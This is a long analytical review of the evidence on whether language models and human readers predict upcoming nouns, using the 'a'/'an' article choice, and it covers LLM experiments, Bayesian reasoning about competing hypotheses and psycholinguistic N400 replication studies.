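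A model that fails at Hangman could still commit to "accountant" long enough to choose the article. Hangman requires holding a secret word over several turns, whereas the noun comes right after "an" or soon afterwards. The noun also helps the network predict the article, but an unstated number doesn't help it predict a reply such as "Got it!". The probability of 0.60 is much more direct evidence about the accountant sentence than any of these games.

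### How the drawn token narrows the options

If the network keeps several nouns open, much of the narrowing to one happens as words are randomly drawn. In the worked example, drawing "an" raises the probability of "accountant" from 0.58 to 0.83 and lowers that of "bookkeeper" from 0.24 to 0.03. The probabilities change because the network is now predicting from a longer context that includes the drawn "an". Its estimate of how people write is the same as before.

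Noci and colleagues write that ordinary generation forces a model to commit at every step, by which they mean commit to the token it prints. A model can do that without having settled on a later word. After it prints "an", the next word has to start with a vowel sound, but the text could still continue with "accountant", "auditor" or "experienced bookkeeper".

Committing to a token too early can still lead to mistakes. Noci and colleagues give the example of a small Sudoku in which the row and column of the first empty cell allow either 1 or 3. A later cell can hold only 3, so the first must be 1. A model that fills in the cells in order has to choose before it writes anything about the later cell. Noci and colleagues trained a model to compute several steps ahead internally before printing certain tokens, and it solved 35.5% of full-sized Sudokus, compared with 12.5% for a model with standard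 training.

*Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) examines how much one draw can change in longer texts. The researchers took a greedy answer from GPT-3.5 and, at each position, had the model complete the text 30 times from each alternative token with a probability of at least 5%. This showed how the probabilities of the final answers changed from one position to the next.

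In one example, GPT-3.5 had to identify an actress from her date of birth as the first step of a longer question. Most completions ended with the correct final answer, Robin Tunney, until the 34th token. There the greedy text named Mia Sara, and nearly all completions from that point ended with her. In a math problem, the final answer depended on whether the model opened a bracket to add an unnecessary detail. Bigelow and colleagues found at least one such sudden change in 63% of answers in a letter puzzle, 27% to 43% in four sets of math and knowledge questions, and none in a simple coin-flip task. Where they found no change, the model usually favored one outcome throughout.

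With thirty completions, some apparent jumps could be sampling noise. *Forking Fast* (2026) reports that with much more sampling the curves become smooth at almost all positions, but some sharp changes remain, occasionally after a single token. Noise is therefore unlikely to explain all the jumps.

Bigelow and colleagues compare this with human speech. Someone who means to say "Billy woke up in a hotel" but says "hole" by accident will probably correct the mistake and continue with the hotel story. A language model might well continue with a story about a hole. They suggest that people usually plan to some extent before speaking, while language models without hidden reasoning determine the content of their text as they generate it.

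The contrast fits the results but doesn't test whether the network represented the hotel beforehand. A network that represented both "hotel" and "hole" as possible continuations would also follow whichever word the program drew. Even a committed network might switch, since its next forward pass must continue a text that now contains "hole". The sudden changes do show that several outcomes were still possible shortly before the draw.

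### False first steps

If later text can change what a model is likely to write, an early prediction may not last. Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, propose that this happens in a regular way. They start from the idea that a next-token probability sums over whole responses, and use Bayes' rule to describe how the context changes the weight of each response:

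P(response | prompt) ∝ P(prompt | response) × P(response).

The last term is the prior, or how likely the response is without the prompt. Yan and colleagues argue that human text differs slightly from model-generated text, so a human prompt leaves the model uncertain about which responses fit, and the prior has a strong influence at first. As the model adds its own text, the context becomes more familiar, and the response that suits the prompt gains weight. They predict that a model's plans will shift early in a response and then settle, and that early errors will correct themselves.

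In their first experiment, the researchers asked two small models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, to guess the heights of random British adults. Each model produced 69 sequences of 60 guesses using greedy decoding, and each sequence began with a different height. The researchers then used regressions to predict later guesses from the model's internal states. The predictions were best for the next few tokens and quickly got worse with distance. But when the researchers always predicted eight tokens ahead, accuracy rose as the sequence went on. By the end, the regressions accounted for nearly 80% of the variation between sequences for Llama and almost all of it for Qwen.

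Yan and colleagues see this as a plan that becomes firmer as the model's own text accumulates. A simpler explanation is that greedy text is often repetitive, and if the guesses fall into a repeating pattern, the last few predict the next ones even without a plan. The prompt asked for a separate random person each time, but this doesn't guarantee independent guesses. Each regression also had only 69 examples and several thousand internal values to work with, so a close fit is easy to get, although the method penalizes complicated fits. Greedy choice also hides whether the model has committed to a number or only favors it with limited confidence, since it picks the most probable number in both cases.

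In the second experiment, the researchers drew 64 numbers from a normal distribution with a known mean and asked the models to continue the series with 64 more. They then gave the models only these generated numbers and had them continue again. They repeated this 100 times for each of seven means between −50 and 50. The first numbers after the real samples tended to be too low, and later ones moved towards the true mean. When the true mean was 10, for example, Llama's first number averaged −1.9 after real samples and 9.4 after its own numbers.

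With real samples, the first number was significantly off in six of the seven conditions for Llama and four for Qwen. With generated samples, those counts fell to four and two. But for Llama, the average moved further from the true mean at 30 and −30, and for Qwen, none of the seven direct comparisons between real and generated samples was significant. The early errors and later corrections are fairly clear, but there is much less support for the idea that unfamiliar human text causes them.

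Yan and colleagues also start from the questionable premise that, by Blondel and colleagues' equivalence theorem, training for next-token prediction teaches a model to plan whole responses. They therefore look for something that interferes with this ability when the model generates text. But the theorem applies even to models with no foresight, so the short range of the predictions may need no special explanation. The corrections in the second experiment could simply reflect better estimates from a longer context.

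Even so, the shifting averages would be hard to explain if the models had fixed all their numbers at the start. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that free text may not show the same pattern. Such shifts should also matter less for an article, because at most a few tokens usually separate "an" from its noun, which leaves little generated text that could change the prediction.

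## What article choices can and cannot reveal

Suppose a model writes "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant." Whether this is evidence of looking ahead depends on what else could have produced the sentence. An observation favors one hypothesis over another only if it is more probable under the first, however well it fits both.

At least five hypotheses could explain how a network arrives at its probability for "an":

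- Base rate: the network ignores the context and uses the overall frequency of the two articles.
- Direct association: surface cues such as "financial records" raise or lower the probability of "an", and the network represents no later word.
- Full weighing: the network represents all the likely next words, and each affects the article in proportion to its probability.
- One candidate with limited confidence: the network represents only the most likely word and relies on the base rate for the rest.
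- Commitment: the network has settled on one word and chooses the article that fits it.

### One correct "an"

In the worked example, 0.10 of the probability belongs to continuations without an article. If "an" makes up 0.15 of all indefinite articles, close to the earlier ratio of six "a" to one "an", the base rate gives "an" a probability of about 0.14. Considering one candidate with limited confidence gives 0.56, weighing all the candidates gives 0.60, and committing to "accountant" as the next word gives nearly 1. Direct association can also give 0.60 if the network has learned the right strength for the cue.

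If the program always prints the most probable token, the base-rate hypothesis predicts "a" and the other four hypotheses predict "an". A correct "an" therefore rules out the base-rate hypothesis but doesn't change the odds among the other four.

If the program samples, a single "an" doesn't even rule out the base rate, which produces "an" about 14% of the time. If each of the five hypotheses starts with a probability of 20%, one sampled "an" lowers the base rate to about 5%, raises commitment to 34%, and leaves the other three close to 20%. Commitment gains only because it makes "an" almost certain. More draws from the same context would soon distinguish a 0.60 probability of "an" from 0.14 or 1, but distinguishing 0.60 from 0.56 would take several hundred.

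A correct "a" is even weaker evidence. Hanna and Ameisen's test set contains 458 descriptions of professions and objects, and 353 of the answers take "a". A model that always wrote "a" would get 77% of the articles right, so they report results for the two articles separately.

Hanna and Ameisen also consider whether a model might treat "an accountant" as one long word. Choosing "an" would then involve no more planning than choosing the first token of any other word. They find this implausible because larger models also choose correctly between "is" and "are" before a number, as in "there is 1 dog left", and such a phrase is unlikely to be a fixed unit. The argument is reasonable, but it relies on a different task, since correct article choices alone are consistent with both planning and treating the phrase as one word.

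### Two bags of fruit

A better test compares two contexts in which the most likely word stays the same and only its competitors change. The following pair is a hypothetical example.

Suppose a model reads "A bag holds eight apples, eight oranges and four bananas. Someone takes out one fruit without looking. It is". If each fruit's probability matches its share of the bag and the fruit's name comes right after the article, "apple" and "orange" have a probability of 0.40 each and "banana" has 0.20. In a second context, the bag holds eight apples, six bananas and six pears. "Apple" still has 0.40, but "banana" and "pear" have 0.30 each.

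| Hypothesis | P(an), bag with oranges | P(an), bag with pears |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| One candidate with limited confidence | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Commitment | near 1 | near 1 |
| Full weighing | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Direct association | depends on the cues | depends on the cues |

If a network uses every candidate, its probability for "an" is the total probability of the fruits that begin with a vowel sound. A network that uses one candidate gives "an" the 0.40 probability of "apple" plus 15% of the remaining 0.60, which makes 0.49 for either bag. (With oranges in the bag, the candidate could equally be "orange", but the result is the same.) A committed network has selected a fruit that takes "an" for both bags.

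Under greedy choice, the printed articles alone can distinguish full weighing from commitment. Full weighing produces "an" for the bag with oranges and "a" for the bag with pears, while commitment produces "an" for both. The base rate and the single candidate each produce "a" for both bags, so telling those two apart requires the probabilities.

A real model's probabilities won't match any row exactly. The change from one bag to the other is more informative than either probability alone, because a model that takes all the candidates into account but generally gives "an" too little probability will still give it more when there are oranges. Researchers should also look at each wording separately, because an average can hide commitments that change with the wording.

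### How an association can imitate weighing

Direct association can produce the same probabilities as full weighing, even if the network doesn't represent which fruit comes next. At the base rate, the odds of "an" against "a" are 0.15 to 0.85, or about 0.18. Suppose the network multiplies these odds by 3.8 when "apples" appears in the context and by 6 when "oranges" appears. With both words present, the odds are about 4, so "an" has a probability of 0.80. With only "apples", the odds are 0.67 and the probability is 0.40. Full weighing gives the same probabilities in both contexts.

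We can make this harder by changing only the numbers. Suppose one bag holds eight apples, six oranges, four bananas and two pears, and another holds eight apples, two oranges, six bananas and four pears. Full weighing gives "an" a probability of 0.70 for the first bag and 0.50 for the second. The shortcut gives the same answer for both because they contain the same fruit names. To get both right, an association would have to link each number to the initial sound of the fruit beside it and compare the totals. A network that does this is already close to weighing the candidates.

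The bags also avoid a circular test. In an ordinary sentence, a researcher has to find out how likely each noun is. The model's own probabilities for "an accountant", "an auditor" and so on always add up to its probability for "an", even for the bigram model, so the noun probabilities have to come from somewhere else, such as people's completions or the model's answers in a format that doesn't need an article.

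*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Semantic Relation Knowledge of Pretrained Language Models* (2024) shows how difficult it is to remove the article's influence. Some of its test sentences need an indefinite article before the missing noun, and a fixed article would favor nouns whose first sound matches it. The researchers therefore run each of these sentences with both "a" and "an" and average the predictions, weighted by how common each article is in a large corpus of American English.

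These weights ignore the context. In the accountant example, weights of 0.85 for "a" and 0.15 for "an" would give "bookkeeper" a probability of 0.62 as the word right after the article, and "accountant" 0.13. Yet "an accountant" is more than twice as likely as "a bookkeeper". Weighting the articles by the model's own probabilities would fix this but make the test circular again.

### Experiments that come close

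No published experiment appears to have kept the most likely word fixed while changing its competitors. Gwern's zoo prompts used two contexts, but these differed in both the likely animal and much of the wording.

The questions in *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) would be a good starting point. *What's the Plan?* pairs nouns of the same kind that need different articles, such as "elephant" and "whale". It has 18 questions that strongly suggest each noun, and seven neutral questions for each pair that either noun could answer, such as "What large mammal is endangered?" It keeps a suggestive question only if at least two of three small models answered it correctly. The suggestive questions therefore have one obvious answer, so full weighing, a single candidate and commitment all predict nearly the same probability of "an".

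The neutral questions are more promising because two nouns compete, but Maar and colleagues wanted to test the effect of changing the models' internal states, so they counted the articles and nouns in finished answers. By the time a model writes the noun, it has already written the article, so these counts can't provide the independent noun probabilities that the test needs.

An experiment with invented words gives stronger evidence against some types of association. In *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, Kim and Lee (2026) asked whether models memorize the article for each familiar word or apply something more like a rule. A model converts each input token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Kim and Lee found a direction in these embeddings that separates words following "an" from words following "a". They then created 500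 artificial embeddings that resembled those of ordinary words and varied each one only along this direction.

Each model had to translate a Chinese sentence meaning that someone saw one of these invented words, continuing an English answer that began with "I saw". The Chinese sentence doesn't indicate whether to use "a" or "an". In all three models, which had one to three billion parameters, the probability of "an" minus that of "a" was strongly negative when the invented word resembled words that start with a consonant sound, and positive when it resembled words that start with a vowel sound.

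The base rate can't explain this, because nothing else in the context changed. Memorized links between particular words and articles can't explain it either, since the models had never seen the invented words in training. But the invented word was already in the Chinese sentence, so a network could have used the word's sound feature to choose the article directly, without representing the word as the next one in English. The context also suggested only one noun, so the experiment doesn't show whether a network with several candidates would weigh them all.

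The preference for "an" was weaker than the preference for "a", and Kim and Lee attribute this to the base rate. A network that considers a single noun with limited confidence would produce this pattern. If it puts a probability of 0.80 on the noun and splits the rest between the articles by their base rate, a noun that starts with a vowel sound gives "an" 0.83 and "a" 0.17, a difference of 0.66. A noun that starts with a consonant sound gives "an" 0.03 and "a" 0.97, a difference of −0.94. A network that weighs every candidate could also produce the pattern, because the translation might put an adjective before the noun, and most English adjectives start with a consonant sound.

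Kim and Lee also asked the models directly whether the invented word began with a vowel or consonant sound. The feature that controlled the article had a much weaker and less consistent effect on these yes-or-no answers. Asking a model about a word's sound is therefore a poor substitute for measuring the probability of the article.

### Supplying the other article

Researchers can also supply the article that doesn't fit the expected noun and see how the model continues. After "Someone who handles financial records is a", the model might change the noun and write "bookkeeper", insert an adjective and write "certified accountant", or write the ungrammatical "a accountant". If it still writes "accountant", that does not necessarily mean it had planned the word and kept to that plan.

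The next forward pass is the same whether the researcher typed "a" or the program sampled it, so the test measures only the model's probabilities for the words that follow "a". To learn anything about planning from those probabilities, we need to know what probabilities a good predictor without a plan would assign.

Ordinary conditioning on "a" predicts a change of noun. In the worked example, 73% of the people who write "a" continue with "bookkeeper", so a well-calibrated model should usually do the same. The change doesn't rule out an earlier commitment to "accountant" either, because a network with that commitment can still switch once the context contains "a".

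BERT, which fills in a blank using the text on both sides instead of writing from left to right, also changes its nouns to fit the article. According to *What BERT is not* (2019), its top five words for the blank in "A hammer is a ___" were "hammer", "tool", "weapon", "nail" and "device". With "an" before the blank, they were "object", "instrument", "axe", "implement" and "explosive". BERT was filling in one word after an article it had been given, so planning isn't needed to explain the change of noun. It also ranked "axe" third, although a hammer isn't an axe.

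An inserted adjective is more interesting because it keeps the expected noun. A network that is still committed to "accountant" after reading "a" should nearly always insert an adjective or make a grammatical error. But in the worked example, 27% of the people who write "a" continue with "certified accountant". Only a rate far above 27% would suggest that the model favors the noun more than ordinary conditioning requires, and a model that overestimates how often people write "certified" could also produce a rate that high.

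Good prediction alone can produce an ungrammatical phrase like "a octopus", even though such a phrase looks like the clearest sign of a plan. Suppose that after "A sea creature with eight arms and no bones is", 97% of people write "an octopus", 1% mistakenly write "a octopus", and 2% write "a" followed by something else. Among those who write "a", a third continue with "octopus". A perfectly calibrated model would therefore give "octopus" a probability of 0.33 after "a", without having planned anything. The network can also work out the noun again after "a", because the description of the animal is still in the context.

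In this example, "a" is also an unusual token to give the model, and Yan and colleagues suspect that unfamiliar text disrupts a model's planning. Their evidence was weak, but it still makes sense to test contexts where both articles are reasonably likely, such as the accountant sentence.

### What happened when researchers tried it

Hanna and Ameisen ran a version of this test on the Qwen-3 models. When they supplied the correct article, models with more than four billion parameters produced the intended noun over 80% of the time. With the wrong article, the best models still produced it 30% to 40% of the time, whether the noun needed "a" or "an". Hanna and Ameisen conclude that models sometimes plan a word so strongly that they produce it even when it conflicts with the article.

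The results don't require this explanation. The wrong article reduced accuracy by more than half, so it had a large effect on the noun. In the remaining cases, the model could have computed the noun from the description in the next forward pass and given too little weight to the article. The scoring also checked only whether the model's word matched the intended noun, so it doesn't show whether the model chose a new noun or inserted an adjective, which is the most useful distinction in this test.

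Their experiment with "is" and "are" gives a stronger reason for doubt. The models read, for example, that there were five dogs and that a certain number went away, then had to state how many remained. When the researchers supplied the wrong verb, the smaller models still gave the correct number almost every time, even when this produced "there are 1 dog". The models with 14 and 32 billion parameters did much worse. After "is", they tended to say that one animal remained, whatever the correct answer was.

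The smallest models stuck to the expected number most often when the verb was wrong, but they usually failed to choose "is" when the answer was one, even though they could calculate the number. The larger models chose the correct verb in advance, yet changed the number to suit a wrong verb. Greater sensitivity to grammar explains this better than weaker plans do, so sticking to the expected word is a poor sign of planning.

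Maar and colleagues got a different result with another large model, Gemma3 27B. Their questions had the form "There were 7 keys but 4 were lost. How many keys are left?", and the answer began with "Now there". The model produced the correct verb at least 97.5% of the time. But when the researchers supplied "is", it never continued with "1". The prompts differed from Hanna and Ameisen's, so the two studies aren't directly comparable. But models that usually produce the correct verb before the number can respond to a wrong verb in opposite ways, so that response is a poor measure of planning.

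Supplying "is" alone was more useful as a control. Maar and colleagues also changed the model's internal state at the question mark to favor the answer 1. For the question about keys, the model then wrote "is" in 93% of cases and "1" in 58%. This could be what they call improvisation, in which the model produces the verb without representing the answer, and the verb then influences the number. But supplying "is" alone never led to "1", so the verb can't account for the change in the number. This is good evidence against improvisation for that question, but across the test questions, changing the internal state turned the answer from 3 into 1 only 9% of the time.

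### Are article choices non-diagnostic?

The argument from marginalization implies that a single correct article choice reveals almost nothing about how a model works, because every good predictor gives "an" the right probability. Full probabilities across well-designed contexts can reveal more, because the hypotheses predict different changes in those probabilities. If a model gave "an" about 0.80 for the bag with oranges and 0.40 for the bag with pears, and behaved similarly with other bags, we could reject the base-rate, single-candidate and commitment hypotheses.

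We would still not know whether the model does full weighing or uses associations good enough to imitate it. A lookup table with an entry for every possible bag would pass any test of this kind, so article probabilities can never rule out every form of association. But the simpler shortcuts that a real network could learn fail in some contexts. For example, the shortcut based on fruit names fails when only the numbers change. Researchers can rule out these shortcuts one at a time, and full weighing becomes more plausible with each new type of context that the model gets right.

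*Understanding or Memorizing?* (2026) uses similar reasoning to study German definite articles, which depend on the noun's gender and grammatical case. It examines how changes in article probabilities spread across combinations of gender and case, because different internal mechanisms should generalize differently. English has fewer such combinations, so a test with "a" and "an" depends more on varying the context.

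Using more of the model's output doesn't remove the problem. *Next-ToBE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures how well a model anticipates later text by checking how far its next-token probabilities already cover the tokens that appear later. A model could score well because it gives high probability to words that suit the topic. It could also represent "accountant" clearly with little effect on its score, since hardly anyone writes "is accountant" and the noun's probability right after "is" should be close to zero.

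Article probabilities are weak evidence of planning. "An" and "accountant" would tend to occur together even if the model had no plan, because "an" itself makes "accountant" more likely as the next word.

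## The same inference in studies of human readers

Psycholinguists, who study how people produce and understand language, used "a" and "an" to test for foresight long before anyone ran such tests on language models. A reader doesn't choose the article, so these researchers measure how the brain responds to it. If people who expect "kite" find "an" harder to process than "a", they must have expected something about the noun before they saw it.

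The experiments use two measures. Cloze probability is the share of people who continue an unfinished sentence with a particular word. The N400 is a negative swing in scalp voltage about 400 milliseconds after a word appears, and it is smaller when the word's meaning is easier to process.

### The kite and the airplane

In *Probabilistic word pre-activation during language comprehension inferred from electrical brain activity*, DeLong, Urbach and Kutas (2005) had 32 people read 80 sentences one word at a time. One sentence began "The day was breezy so the boy went outside to fly" and continued with either "a kite" or "an airplane". In a separate test, 86% of people gave "a" as the next word after "to fly", and 89% gave "kite" after "to fly a".

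A smaller N400 at "kite" than at "airplane" could mean that readers predicted "kite", or only that "kite" is easier to fit into the sentence once it has appeared. But "a" and "an" mean the same thing, so any difference in the N400 between them should come from what the reader expected. DeLong and colleagues found that the N400 shrank as cloze probability rose, for the articles as well as the nouns. They concluded that readers activate likely words in advance, including their first sounds, and that this activation is stronger for more probable words.

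In *Large-scale replication study reveals a limit on probabilistic prediction in language comprehension*, Nieuwland, Politzer-Ahles and colleagues (2018) point out that the statistics behind this were fragile. DeLong and colleagues had sorted the words into ten bands of cloze probability and averaged the brain responses within each band, so they had only ten averages to correlate with cloze. The lowest band held 37.5% of the data and the highest about 4%, yet both counted equally. At one central electrode the correlation was 0.68, with a 95% interval from 0.09 to 0.92.

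### Nine laboratories repeat the experiment

Nieuwland and colleagues repeated the study with 334 people in nine laboratories and published their analysis plan beforehand. When they used the original method, no laboratory found the expected correlation for articles at the electrodes where DeLong and colleagues had reported it. Two laboratories found a significant correlation in the opposite direction.

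They also ran a more sensitive analysis that used every individual response instead of ten averages. A rise in cloze probability from 0 to 100% changed the response to the noun by 2.22 microvolts, but changed the response to the article by only 0.29 microvolts (95% interval −0.08 to 0.67, p = 0.13). The team estimated the original article effect at roughly 1.25 microvolts. The new data are very hard to reconcile with an effect that large, but they are compatible with a small one.

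Even the 0.29-microvolt difference may be partly noise. The recordings already differed by 0.16 microvolts before the article appeared, when readers of both versions had seen the same words. DeLong and colleagues had corrected for earlier voltage differences by using the half-second before each word as a baseline, although their paper didn't mention the correction. With it, the article effect in the new data fell to 0.14 microvolts (p = 0.50).

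The readers knew the rule for choosing between "a" and "an". In a control experiment, the same people read short sentences such as "David found an apple", some with the wrong article, and their brains responded differently to a noun when the article before it was wrong.

But a reader who expects "kite" and sees "an" can still expect "an old kite". Nieuwland and colleagues report that a noun directly follows only 33% of indefinite articles in large collections of English. Readers may therefore predict a noun without predicting its position, or see "an" and expect the same noun one word later. In either case, a reader firmly committed to "kite" could show no response to "an", so the missing effect doesn't show that readers had no noun in mind.

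### The case for a logarithmic scale

In *Prediction (or not) during language processing*, a commentary that had not been peer-reviewed, Yan, Kuperberg and Jaeger (2017) argued that the replication had measured predictability on the wrong scale. They preferred surprisal, the logarithm of 1/p, where p is the word's probability. In base 2, each halving of the probability adds one bit of surprisal, so a drop from 0.02 to 0.01 counts as much as a drop from 0.50 to 0.25. Studies of reading times suggest that processing difficulty follows surprisal more closely than raw probability.

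They reanalyzed the nine-laboratory data and found that the logarithm of cloze probability did predict the response to the article (p = 0.015). But this result depends on the correction for earlier voltage differences. With the half-second baseline that DeLong and colleagues used, the p-value was 0.277.

The logarithm also gives most weight to the articles whose probabilities are least certain. Only 44 people had supplied the article completions, so the smallest cloze probability above zero was 1/44, or about 0.02. A fifth of the articles had a cloze probability of zero, which has no logarithm, so the reanalysis assigned them small positive values. In their published reply to reviewers, Nieuwland and colleagues wrote that the result depended entirely on these articles and that the effect changed direction without them.

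This objection is strong but not decisive. If surprisal is the right measure, the least expected articles should produce the largest responses, so removing them also removes much of the effect researchers are looking for. To settle this, they would need completions from thousands of people instead of 44. The two teams disagree less than their exchange suggests, since both accept that the data contain some evidence of a small effect.

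### How far an article shifts expectations

It isn't obvious why the brain's response to "an", a word with almost no meaning of its own, should follow its surprisal. Yan, Kuperberg and Jaeger propose that the response reflects how much the article changes the reader's expectations about the meaning of the coming noun. The article changes these probabilities by Bayes' rule, as it did in the accountant example. The size of the whole change is called Bayesian surprise, and it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the probabilities after the article and those before it. With n for the noun, c for the context and x for the article, it is

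the sum over all n of P(n | x, c) × log [P(n | x, c) / P(n | c)].

In an invented example, a reader of the breezy-day sentence expects the noun right after the article and gives "kite" a probability of 0.80 and "plane" and "airplane" 0.10 each. "An" leaves only "airplane", whose probability rises from 0.10 to 1. The Bayesian surprise is the base-2 logarithm of that tenfold increase, or 3.32 bits. The surprisal of "an" is also 3.32 bits, because "an" had a probability of 0.10.

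The two quantities are equal whenever the noun fully determines the article. The article then rules out some nouns and multiplies the probability of each remaining one by 1/P(x | c). Every logarithm in the sum therefore equals the article's surprisal, and so does their weighted average.

This equality can fail when an adjective comes between the article and the noun. Suppose 0.03 of the probability of "kite" comes from "an old kite". The probability of "an" then rises to 0.13, and after seeing "an", the reader still gives "kite" a probability of 0.23 and "airplane" 0.77.

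| Article | Noun always comes next: surprisal | Noun always comes next: Bayesian surprise | "An old kite" possible: surprisal | "An old kite" possible: Bayesian surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| an | 3.32 | 3.32 | 2.94 | 1.85 |

Bayesian surprise, which measures the shift in expectations about the noun, can be lower than the article's surprisal but never higher. Yan, Kuperberg and Jaeger estimated both from collections of British and American English and found them highly correlated, although the estimates were crude because they used only one word of context. If the brain responds to the shift, surprisal should therefore predict the response fairly well too.

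This bears on whether readers weigh many candidates, because Bayesian surprise is a sum over all the nouns the reader considers possible. Levy (2008) proved a similar equivalence for predictions about sentence structure. Kuperberg and Jaeger (2015), in *What do we mean by prediction in language comprehension?*, take the equivalence as indirect evidence that people hold several predictions in parallel, since surprisal predicts reading times and brain responses.

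I find this support weak for the same reason that the marginalization argument doesn't show how a network arrives at its output. Surprisal depends only on the probability of the article. A reader who had learned only that "an" is rare after "went outside to fly" would find it just as surprising, without thinking of any noun.

### A mismatched article or a revised noun

An effect at the article could arise at several points. Yan, Kuperberg and Jaeger describe a sequence in which the reader imagines a boy flying a kite, predicts the meaning of "kite", then its form, and finally the form of the article. When "an" appears, it may simply clash with the predicted "a", or it may also lead the reader to revise the prediction about the noun.

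In a footnote, they consider a shorter route, the human version of direct association, in which the context suggests the article directly. They think this route would have trouble explaining a response like the N400, because researchers associate the N400 with meaning and the article has so little of it. But a 2012 reanalysis of the original data by DeLong and colleagues found that the article effect peaked further forward on the head than the noun effect and was significant only between 254 and 357 milliseconds. The article effect may therefore not have been an ordinary N400.

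The question also arises in languages where articles show grammatical gender. *Got it right up front?* (Haeuser and Borovsky, 2025), a review of this research, lists three possible sources of an effect before the noun: readers may notice that the article doesn't fit the noun they expected, they may update their prediction of the noun, or they may have predicted the article itself. The review credits the third idea to Fleur and colleagues (2020) and also cites them for the second. These processes can occur together, so evidence for one doesn't exclude the others.

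Comparing surprisal with Bayesian surprise could distinguish these two explanations. If readers respond to a clash with the article they predicted, their response should vary with the article's surprisal. If they revise their prediction of the noun, the response should be weaker where an adjective could easily follow the article and keep the expected noun possible, as "old" does in the table. Yan, Kuperberg and Jaeger knew of no study that had tested Bayesian surprise on the article effect, and the high correlation between the two measures would make such a test difficult.

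### One prediction or several

Suppose 55% of people continue a sentence with one word, 25% with another and 20% with a third. Kuperberg and Jaeger distinguish three accounts of how a single reader predicts the next word. In all-or-nothing prediction, the reader expects one word and has to start again if it doesn't appear. In serial graded prediction, the reader expects the most likely word with a certain strength and turns to the next most likely if the first doesn't appear. In parallel graded prediction, all three words are active at once, with strengths of 0.55, 0.25 and 0.20.

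The graded responses in these experiments are averages over many readers and sentences, so they can't easily distinguish the accounts. Reviewers pointed out to Nieuwland and colleagues that all-or-nothing predictions on single trials can produce a graded average. If 86 of 100 readers predict only "a" and the other 14 only "an", then "an" surprises 86 of them completely, and the average response is 86% of the maximum. Researchers have to average because the N400 is usually too faint to measure in a single recording.

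The shape of the relationship between cloze probability and the average response could help test whether prediction is all-or-nothing. If it is, the average response should rise in a straight line as cloze probability falls. A fall from 0.10 to 0.01 would raise the response by only 9% of the maximum, but it raises surprisal by 3.3 bits, as much as a fall from 1 to 0.10. A reliable logarithmic effect would count against simple all-or-nothing prediction, but the article data are too uncertain at low probabilities to show one. Serial prediction might also produce a similar curve, because a reader would have to work through more candidates to reach an unlikely word.

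Another approach is to vary the strength of the competing words. Haeuser and Borovsky describe a study by Staub and colleagues (2015) in which participants completed sentences aloud as quickly as possible. Participants produced unusual completions faster when the sentence also had a strongly favored completion. Staub and colleagues explain this as a race in which several words gain activation at once and the first to reach a threshold is spoken. If so, people weigh several candidates and then commit to one. But participants had to produce a word, which ordinary reading doesn't require.

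Haeuser and Borovsky also describe a study by Brothers and colleagues (2023) that measured the N400 to likely words with and without a strong competitor. The N400 varied with the word's cloze probability, and a competitor made no further difference unless the two candidates were closely related in meaning, in which case the N400 was smaller. The researchers concluded that people activate several words together and that related words make each other easier to process. This fits parallel prediction well, but averaging across readers is a problem here too. If some readers had predicted only "milk" and others only "cream", each group would probably find the other's word easier to process because the meanings overlap. The study also measured responses to the candidates themselves, not to an article before them.

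Haeuser and Borovsky tested articles directly, using German, where the word for "the" depends on the gender of the noun. In one example, Anne is afraid of spiders and so dislikes going down into "the" next word. A reader may expect "den Keller" (the basement) but instead see "das", which fits "Schlafzimmer" (bedroom). In the experiment, 79 adults read sentences on a screen and pressed a key for each new word.

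To measure competition, the researchers had asked 40 students for two completions of each sentence. They defined imbalance as the share who gave the most common first answer minus the share who gave the most common second answer. If 70% wrote "milk" first for a sentence about drinking coffee with something, and 50% wrote "cream" second, the imbalance would be 0.2. Thirty-two sentences were suitable for this analysis.

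People read the article faster when one completion dominated than when two were close in probability, whether or not the article fit the expected noun. The effect was small, about 5 milliseconds for each standard deviation increase in imbalance, judging by the paper's power calculations. Haeuser and Borovsky conclude that readers make several predictions and weigh them by likelihood.

A reader who considers only one candidate, with limited confidence, could produce much the same result. Imbalance had a correlation of 0.67 with the probability of the best completion, so the best completion also tended to be less probable in balanced sentences. Haeuser and Borovsky argue that imbalance adds information beyond this probability, but their design doesn't hold it fixed while changing the alternatives, as the example with two bags of fruit does. The slowdown also didn't depend on which article appeared,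 so it may reflect general uncertainty about the sentence instead of a comparison with particular nouns.

### What the article evidence has settled about people

The response to the noun is well established. When Nieuwland and colleagues analyzed individual responses, more predictable nouns produced a smaller N400 in all nine laboratories. They note that their results are not evidence against prediction in general. The results weaken support for the stronger claim that readers routinely predict the first sound of the next word, in proportion to its probability.

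Articles with grammatical gender are a better test of whether people predict a noun. In Spanish, "el" signals a masculine noun even if an adjective comes in between, so it can immediately rule out an expected feminine noun. Several experiments in Spanish and Dutch have found a response to such articles before the noun appeared. These results are better evidence of represented lookahead in people than the English results, at least for highly predictable nouns. But the effects vary in timing and direction, and some have failed to replicate.

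It also remains doubtful that listeners predict the sounds of coming words. Poulton and Nieuwland (2022), in *Can You Hear What's Coming?*, tested 48 people, more than twice as many as earlier studies, and failed to replicate a brain response that researchers had taken as a sign of such prediction.

In a recent review, *Evaluating the compatibility of predictive coding as a model of linguistic predictability*, Copeland and Payne (2026) still count the English article effect among the findings that suggest prediction. They also note that differences in method may limit what the failed replication shows. But they describe the effect as clearly small and difficult to replicate, and they call for more evidence about the conditions in which readers predict the form of a word.

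## Evidence from inside language models

Researchers can read and change every number in a language model's forward pass, so they can remove a representation of "accountant" and check whether the probability of "an" falls. If it does, the network was using that representation to predict the article. Psycholinguists can't remove a reader's expectation of "kite" in a similar way to see whether the response to "an" disappears.

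### Features, circuits and interventions

A transformer is a stack of layers, each with two main parts. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes the information at the current token. Both add their results to a running sum, and the network computes its logits from the final total. An MLP contains thousands of units called neurons, and a neuron's activation is its value on a particular input.

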